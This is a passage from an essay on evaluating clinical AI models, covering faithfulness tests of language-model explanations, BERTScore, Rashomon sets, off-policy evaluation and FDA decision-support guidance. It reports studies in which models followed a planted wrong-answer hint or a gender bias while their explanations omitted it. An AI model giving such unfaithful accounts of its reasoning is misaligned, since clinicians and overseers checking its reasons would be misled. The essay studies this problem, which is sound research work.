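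Unstable answers can also raise the faithfulness score in this test, even if the cited concepts have no effect. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 70% of the time and another answer 30% of the time. Two runs of the identical question will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which the test would record as a faithfulness score of 0.42. With a 95% to 5% split, the score would be 0.095.

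Bolla and colleagues describe no control for this, such as removing uncited facts or repeating the unchanged question. The closest test they report is rewording, which keeps every fact. Rewording changed the answer 22.5% of the time on average, almost as often as removing a cited concept did. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording changed the answer more often than removal did. The comparison is rough because rewording alters more of the text than a single deletion does, but it leaves little evidence that the missing concepts caused the changes after deletion.

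Their worked example has the same weakness. It describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini correctly chose low parathyroid hormone. Two of the concepts it cited, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that are not among the findings in the case as the paper presents it. Yet both counted as causal under the test because the answer changed when the researchers removed them. The answer also changed after one of the three rewordings of the question.

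The result about consensus is weak for a similar reason. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by 3% to 13%, so an 8.8% overlap between two models is about the same as the overlap between one model's own answers. The measure probably counts "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts.

The study shows that accuracy, consistency and consensus can't replace a test of faithfulness, but it doesn't establish that correct or consistent answers have less faithful explanations.

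### Text that resembles an expert's

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning and recommends testing it by intervention instead of scoring the output alone. A report on Aletheia, a diagnostic assistant, shows how scoring the output can go wrong.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) compared the system's answers with reference answers in *Aletheia* and obtained a BERTScore of 0.909. They take the score as a sign that the system's explanations are coherent as well as correct. They describe its reasoning as "semantically faithful to expert reference answers" and say this matters because a correct diagnosis with incorrect reasoning is dangerous.

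BERTScore uses a language model to turn every word in two texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then matches words by similarity:

precision = average similarity of each word in the output to its closest match in the reference
recall = average similarity of each word in the reference to its closest match in the output
BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

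The calculation compares only the network's explanation with the expert's. It doesn't use the patient's record or run the diagnostic model again, so it can't show which facts the diagnosis depended on. If an expert wrote that the patient with pneumonia needed antibiotics because of fever and a high white cell count, the network's explanation would get an almost perfect score even though the network didn't rely on those two facts. A second network that did rely on them would get the same score for the same words.

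BERTScore isn't a reliable measure of medical correctness either. "Start antibiotics" and "do not start antibiotics" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. Unless researchers rescale the scores, even unrelated English sentences typically score above 0.8 with the language model used here, so 0.909 indicates less similarity than it seems to. The evaluation cases also came from the same templates as 60% of the training data, which would help the system reproduce the expected phrasing.

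In the Aletheia report, "faithful" means close to a reference text, which is at best evidence that an explanation is plausible. Walusimbi and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation of diagnoses covers only ten cases, and clinicians are now testing the system. One stage of the system takes about 46 seconds on a laptop, so an intervention test that removed five facts in turn from each of ten cases would take less than 40 minutes.

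### Do language models' explanations reveal anything?

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used a better-controlled test than Bolla and colleagues. (Matton's group is different from Matsson and colleagues, who compared the policy models.) The researchers removed both cited and uncited facts from 30 MedQA questions, and collected 50 answers to each version to average out most of the random variation. They then correlated each fact's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it. The correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models by 2026. With only 30 questions, the estimates are very uncertain, and the range for Claude is 0.01 to 0.59.

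One question concerns a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated.

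Afolabi and colleagues tested newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 MedQA questions. Blanking out the text behind one reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Redundant clues could explain much of that result, but not what happened when the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct. The models chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases, yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Because the researchers knew the hint had changed the answers, these omissions are strong evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. The position of the correct answer in earlier examples had almost no effect on the models' choices.

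In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited details in the questions, such as changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Among the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 73% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the text of the reasoning. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail.

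They also damaged the written reasoning, for example by deleting a step, and had the models continue from there. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer.

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar patient. The observers were five other language models, and the data included records of heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

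score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score measures how much a model's explanations reduce observers' error rate in predicting its answers. If observers predict 80% of the answers correctly without the explanations and 86% with them, their error rate falls from 20% to 14%, and the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers.

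An explanation might help observers because it is sensible, even if it does not describe the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These scored 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations therefore contain some extra information about how the models behave, but explanations from other models provided most of the benefit.

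These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues used short records with only a few features, where one change can easily alter the prediction, while exam questions contain many overlapping clues. An explanation can also correctly describe a model's general tendency, such as relying heavily on age, but omit what decided a particular case.

### When a checkable reason is enough

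A clinician might reply that this matters little at the bedside, where the important thing is whether the recommendation is justified. A reason the clinician can verify may be more useful than an accurate account of how the model produced the recommendation. Xu and colleagues accept that decorative reasoning can still help a reader check an answer.

*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for detecting risky medical advice, gives two examples of errors that a reader could catch this way without knowing how the model works. In one, an AI response miscalculates a patient's MELD score, a measure of the severity of liver disease, and anyone with the formula can redo the calculation. In the other, a response cites an American guideline to recommend a statin for a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195. The guideline excludes patients above 190, so it doesn't support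 the recommendation, although a statin may still be the right treatment.

A checkable reason is enough when the reader can verify all of it and it would justify the decision regardless of who proposed it. A dose calculation usually meets this standard, but a diagnosis often doesn't, because the explanation may cite accurate findings and omit one that suggests a different diagnosis. Citing sources doesn't solve this problem because, as Bao and colleagues note, it doesn't show how the patient's own findings affected the decision.

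Checking each stated reason also fails to reveal a bias when the options are all acceptable. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of runs. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited the candidates' skills and age but never gender, so confirming those details would not have revealed the bias.

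Most uses of a policy model require faithful explanations, whether or not the model describes clinicians correctly. For example, if an explanation lists cancer as a reason to avoid a TNF inhibitor but the model ignores cancer, someone checking an off-policy evaluation for a missing confounder could wrongly conclude that the evaluation has adjusted for cancer.

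## Choosing a model when accuracy and interpretability are measured separately

Evaluators who have measured each model's fit, tested how well readers understand it and checked its explanations still have to choose one. The argument from domain knowledge implies only that fit and interpretability need separate measurements. It doesn't imply that a model clinicians understand must be less accurate, as many people assume. To establish that trade-off, evaluators would have to find that, among the best available models, the ones readers understand better also predict less well.

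A hospital choosing between two models has to measure both accuracy and interpretability to find out whether it must trade one for the other. If one model is both more accurate and more interpretable, the hospital can choose it without giving up either. If the more interpretable model is less accurate, the hospital can use the same measurements to see how much accuracy it would give up. Because either result is possible, measuring the two properties separately is not evidence that a trade-off exists.

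### Sets of nearly equally accurate models

Many different models often fit the same records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose loss, or error on the training data, is below a chosen threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold slightly above the lowest loss that any model of the same class achieves:

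Rashomon set = all models f with loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε

The number ε is the tolerance, the amount of accuracy that the researchers are willing to give up. A hospital can apply the same idea to AUROC by keeping every model within a tolerance of the best one. It then chooses the model that its doctors understand best. Suppose it has five candidates for predicting when rheumatologists change a treatment:

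| Model | AUROC | Doctors' correct answers in a comprehension test |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.870 | 52% |
| Random forest | 0.868 | 55% |
| Tree with 25 leaves | 0.864 | 68% |
| Tree with 9 leaves | 0.858 | 84% |
| Tree with 4 leaves | 0.831 | 93% |

With a tolerance of 0.015, the hospital keeps every model that scores at least 0.855 and chooses the tree with nine leaves. With a tolerance of 0.005, only the network and the forest remain, and doctors understand neither well. The hospital should therefore set the tolerance before it sees the comprehension results, by asking how much harm a small loss of accuracy would do in the intended use. In the perspective *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, infectious disease doctors prefer the simpler, interpretable model when it matches a black box's accuracy, which is the rule for a tolerance of zero.

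A real Rashomon set may contain far more than five models, and finding them all takes a lot of memory and computing time, even for small decision trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster method that regularly recovers almost the whole set. Experts can then apply knowledge that is hard to build into a formula. A rheumatologist, for example, could look for a tree with a branch for cancer. But *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that there is little research on which of these models to show to which reader, and illustrates the problem with three of 92 versions of a generalised additive model.

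Choosing by readability can also change what happens to individual patients. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) points out that equally good models may give different predictions for the same person. If two models each misclassify 10% of patients and never make the same mistake, their yes-or-no predictions differ for 20% of patients. The hospital should look at those patients before it treats the models as interchangeable.

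### Why a readable model may cost little accuracy

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect removes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for most tables of noisy data, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Noise makes a complicated model likely to fit accidents of the training data and then do worse on new cases. Researchers therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, many of which turn out to be about equally good. If simple models can also approximate complicated ones closely, some of the good models will be simple.

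Noise in clinicians' decisions limits how accurately a model can predict them. If six in ten doctors would give a drug to a certain kind of patient and the records contain nothing that distinguishes those doctors from the rest, even a perfect model can't predict the choice correctly more than 60% of the time. According to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the Rashomon set is probably large when many different algorithms perform similarly, as they do for arthritis and COPD.

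The theory doesn't guarantee a readable model for every dataset. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a simpler model with similar accuracy exists under certain assumptions, including that the simpler class can approximate the larger one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states that black boxes have no performance advantage, which is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover every dataset. Rudin excludes problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs, where large neural networks do much better.

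A poor search for the best model can also make interpretable models look less accurate than they could be. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, his own method from 1984. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and may miss a tree that is both small and accurate. Modern methods search directly for the best small tree, so a comparison that uses only CART may overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

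The Rashomon effect is less helpful for explaining doctors' decisions. Breiman pointed out that two statisticians could each fit a model that passes the usual checks and still draw different conclusions about how the data arose. The hasty and misinformed doctors described earlier pose the same problem. A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a readable account of their decisions, but it also makes it harder to know whether that account is correct.

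### A trade-off measured with people

People who claim a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability usually assume that decision trees and regressions are understandable. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this assumption on people in two public policy settings. One model predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

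Schools could help with only a quarter of their cases, and assessors could inspect only a quarter of theirs, so Bell and colleagues measured precision as well as accuracy. Precision here is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranked highest. The table shows the best score for each type of model.

| | Accuracy, readable | Accuracy, black box | Precision, readable | Precision, black box |
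|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The interpretable model is clearly worse than the black box only in its precision for houses. A county that judged the models by overall accuracy would see almost no difference, but one that could inspect only a quarter of its houses would have a reason to prefer the black box.

For each setting, 168 people who worked in education or real estate took part in a survey. Each saw one readable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest with or without a SHAP explanation. They had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

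Participants showed no statistically significant difference between readable models and black boxes, either in predicting a model's output or in naming its most important feature, and they found the readable models more confusing. They predicted the output of a black box most accurately. Naming the most important feature was hardest for the decision tree, because many participants chose the feature at the top of the diagram whether or not it was the most important.

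This is good evidence against assuming that people understand a model because it is a tree, but weaker evidence that they understand black boxes. Every participant received a summary of which features mattered most overall, so they could name the top feature without understanding how the model used it. The question was also about the whole model but included an individual case, which confused some participants. Each group gave about 160 answers per task, so the study had a roughly even chance of missing a real difference of ten percentage points.

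People in the survey also didn't see the most accurate black box. For houses, XGBoost, a method that combines many small trees, had a precision of 0.85, while the random forest in the survey scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree. Bell and colleagues conclude that there is no general trade-off in either direction. Their results support that, but they don't show that any one housing model was both more precise and easier to understand.

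### Clinical measurements

Newer medical studies often report accuracy but rarely test whether readers understand the models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, a review of AI for a condition that makes muscles stiff, reports accuracies of 74% to 96% for readable models and 87% to 95% for black boxes. According to the review, direct comparisons were limited because the studies differed so much. The overlap shows that some readable models do well, but a readable model tested on an easy task may still have been less accurate than a black box would have been on the same task.

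*Integrated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Tuberculosis Treatment Abandonment Prediction* does report lower predictive performance for interpretable models. It uses the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the patients who abandon treatment and raises few false alarms. Logistic regression scored 0.723 and a decision tree scored 0.716, which the paper reports as 6.4% and 12.3% below the best model. Those percentages can't use the same baseline, because they imply best scores of about 0.77 and 0.82. The paper also gives the two models interpretability scores of 0.95 and 0.90, but these measure the models' structure, and the paper justifies them by the models' visible coefficients and rules.

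The INTERPOLE and POETREE surveys asked clinicians about too few models to establish a relation between understanding and fit. It is therefore still unknown whether models that clinicians understand better are generally less accurate, and a hospital has to measure both clinicians' understanding and accuracy for its own candidate models.

### Do clinicians need an explanation?

In her earlier paper against black boxes, Rudin adds that having many good models gives experts more freedom to choose one they find interpretable. For high-stakes decisions, she would rather use such a model than explain a black box afterwards, because the explanation may be wrong and the black box may be no more accurate.

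The philosopher Alex John London disputes the need for an explanation. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) sets out his argument, which uses the same comparison with drugs as Nigam Shah's. London adds that explanations can mislead because causal knowledge in medicine is incomplete. He argues that hospitals should judge a model by patient outcomes, preferably in a randomised trial, instead of by accuracy on old records. In his view, it matters little that nobody can follow the calculation if the trial shows a benefit.

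Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also favoured thorough validation when they warned in 2021 against relying on post hoc explanations for individual patients. Grote describes an experiment that supports their concern. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a prediction, from trained networks and from networks with random weights. The maps were often the same, so they can't have depended much on what the trained networks had learned.

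The warning doesn't apply equally to every method. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found several methods too unreliable to trust, and LIME and one version of SHAP too slow to be practical for time-series clinical data. But attention, which some networks use to weight parts of a patient's history differently, gave faithful explanations when the researchers used it properly.

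Grote defends readable models as long as they serve a purpose, such as judging whether a model will keep working in a new setting or helping clinicians decide when to overrule it. London's comparison with drugs is weakest on the first purpose, because a drug that works in a trial will usually work in the next hospital too, but a model may not. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, then couldn't grade many of the photographs from a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor.

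Grote also accepts that a simple tree is unlikely to match a neural network on medical images, so he prefers networks with some readable parts. His main example is Barnett and colleagues' mammogram system, which compares a suspicious area with typical examples. Its AUROC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done. If a black box is more accurate, Grote says, the choice may depend on values, and he would favour a model whose workings people understand reasonably well and whose performance is stable.

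*Stop comparing spells* describes a case that average performance can't settle. A model gives a patient who looks well a 73% chance of sepsis within six hours. The doctor's decision depends on whether the model has detected an early change in vital signs or is responding to something irrelevant in the record. London could reply that a trial would show whether doctors should generally act on such alerts. A favourable result would be a good reason to act on them by default, but it wouldn't help the doctor recognise an exception.

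Some of these disagreements are about facts. Rudin writes mainly about tables of noisy data and Grote mainly about images, so they can both be right about how much less accurate a readable model is. Testing a model in a second hospital would show whether its performance carries over, and intervention tests can show whether an explanation describes the model.

More evidence won't settle what the model is for. London wants treatments that benefit patients, while Grote also wants clinicians to be able to question a prediction and share decisions with patients. A guideline committee studying doctors' habits has a third aim, because it has nothing to test in a trial until it turns those habits into advice.

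### A readable tree first, treatment value second

In *Pragmatic Policy Development*, Matsson and colleagues describe practice before estimating the value of a new policy. They fit the trees described earlier (for first treatments, switches and new treatments) to the training records and derive a policy that recommends the most common treatment for each kind of patient. They then use a form of importance sampling on separate test records to estimate how patients would do under that policy.

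The basic version builds the trees and the policy without using outcomes. Clinicians can therefore criticise the description of practice without knowing whether the policy looks beneficial.

The researchers used data from 1,565 arthritis patients and 11,482 sepsis patients, and repeated the procedure on 50 splits of each dataset. In arthritis, the reward at each visit is 10 minus the patient's next disease activity score (CDAI). In sepsis, it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

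| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Any of the three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best past outcome among those three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3–7 | 67.3–89.3 | 2–19 |
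| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

For arthritis, recommending the most common treatment corresponds to an average CDAI of 9.3, compared with 11.1 under current practice. For sepsis, it corresponds to a survival rate of about 87%, compared with 86%.

The last row shows why the effective sample size is essential. The estimated survival rate when sepsis treatments are chosen at random is 99%, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The policies that choose the treatment with the best past outcome also have impressive estimates, but their effective sample sizes are 17 and 7, so those estimates deserve little more confidence than the ones for the reinforcement learning policies.

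The arthritis result for the most common treatment is much better supported than the sepsis result. The middle half of its estimates across the 50 splits runs from 0.4 to 0.8, well above the −1.2 to −1.0 for current practice. For sepsis, the corresponding range is 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the value of current practice. These ranges understate the uncertainty, because every split reuses the same patients.

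Missing confounders could also explain some of the apparent benefit. Rheumatologists usually continue the current drug, so the policy will often recommend that too. Patients who stay on a drug may be doing well in ways that the records don't capture, such as having no side effects, and their good results would then inflate the policy's estimated benefit. A rheumatologist could at least read the trees and notice that they don't include side effects.

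The trees fitted the arthritis records better than the recurrent network and came close to it in sepsis, with an AUROC of 86.8. Matsson and colleagues call the policies interpretable by design. That describes the policies' form, so a hospital would still have to test whether its own clinicians understand them.

### The regulator's criterion

In the United States, the law also distinguishes between how well software performs and whether clinicians can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding.

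According to the FDA, exempt software must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, developers should tell clinicians what the software is for, what information it uses, how they developed and tested it, and which of the patient's data are missing. They should also report the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge how well the software is likely to work for their own patients. The criterion doesn't set a minimum level of performance, such as an AUROC of 0.85 or a proven fall in deaths. A network that nobody could follow might meet a minimum of that kind.

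One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. They provide a summary of its performance, but they don't adequately disclose its inputs, the independence of the training and validation data, or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. The software therefore fails the fourth criterion, however accurate it is. It remains a device under FDA oversight, though failing doesn't mean it is banned.

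The criterion doesn't require a readable model either. FDA accepts machine learning if developers describe the approach in plain language, and says they may need usability testing. A clinician could receive all the information FDA recommends and still misunderstand the model. An unfaithful explanation would be worse, because the clinician would be reviewing reasons that had little to do with the model's recommendation.

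FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent advice, so a sepsis alarm remains a device even if it runs on a simple decision tree. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision moved this limit on urgent advice from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and left it unclear which decisions count as time-critical. By contrast, FDA's examples of exempt software include software that ranks treatments for a patient's type of arthritis, provided that it meets the fourth criterion.

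### A report on two models

Some evaluations combine several properties into one score. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) calculates interpretability as a weighted sum of four measures. One measure covers both whether a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether experts would expect those features. If a network relied on a culture order and its explanation correctly showed this, the explanation would lose points for being medically odd. Reporting the two properties separately would show that the explanation was faithful and had revealed a problem.

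Suppose a hospital has two models of arthritis prescribing, a decision tree with 12 leaves and a recurrent network with SHAP explanations. The hospital uses unusual patients to test comprehension of the models. In a separate test, rheumatologists make decisions on written cases, and specialists rate those decisions. The rheumatologists see the tree's recommendation with the path that led to it, but they see the network's recommendation without its SHAP explanation. One in ten recommendations is wrong.

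| Property | Measure | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | AUROC, all visits | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fit | AUROC, visits where the drug changed | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Fit | Calibration error | 1% | 4% |
| Comprehension | Doctors' correct predictions of the output (guessing: 50%) | 84% | 57% |
| Decision quality | Best treatment chosen, all cases (no model: 60%) | 62% | 71% |
| Decision quality | Best treatment chosen when the advice is wrong (no model: 50%) | 48% | 44% |
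| Faithfulness | Effect of changing cited facts, relative to uncited facts | Path shown is the calculation | 1.1 times |

A real report would add the number of doctors and patients behind each figure and its margin of error, and would write "not tested" where a result was missing. These results support different choices for different uses:

| Intended use | Choice |
|---|---|
| Describing routine prescribing for a guideline | Tree |
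| Describing when doctors change drugs | Neither |
| Weighting records in off-policy evaluation | Tree |
| Advising doctors about individual patients | Network, without its SHAP explanation |

For the guideline, the committee's ability to understand the tree matters more than the tree's slightly lower overall AUROC. But neither model predicts drug changes well enough to describe when doctors make them. To describe that, the hospital would need better data on those visits, perhaps including doctors' stated reasons for switching.

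The tree is also the better choice for off-policy evaluation, because its probabilities are closer to the actual rates and a rheumatologist can check it for missing confounders. If the network had been better calibrated than the tree, the hospital could have used it for the weights, but would have had to check its calibration separately for important groups, such as patients with cancer, instead of trusting the explanations.

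The network has the stronger case for advising doctors, since it raises the share of best choices by 11 points and the tree by only two. Doctors choose worse when the network is wrong, but with these figures it would still help overall unless about two-thirds of its recommendations were wrong. The hospital should leave out the SHAP explanations, which barely distinguish the facts that affect the network's recommendations from those that don't, and confirm the benefit with real patients. Doctors who saw only the recommendation couldn't review its basis, so the network would probably count as a medical device in the United States.
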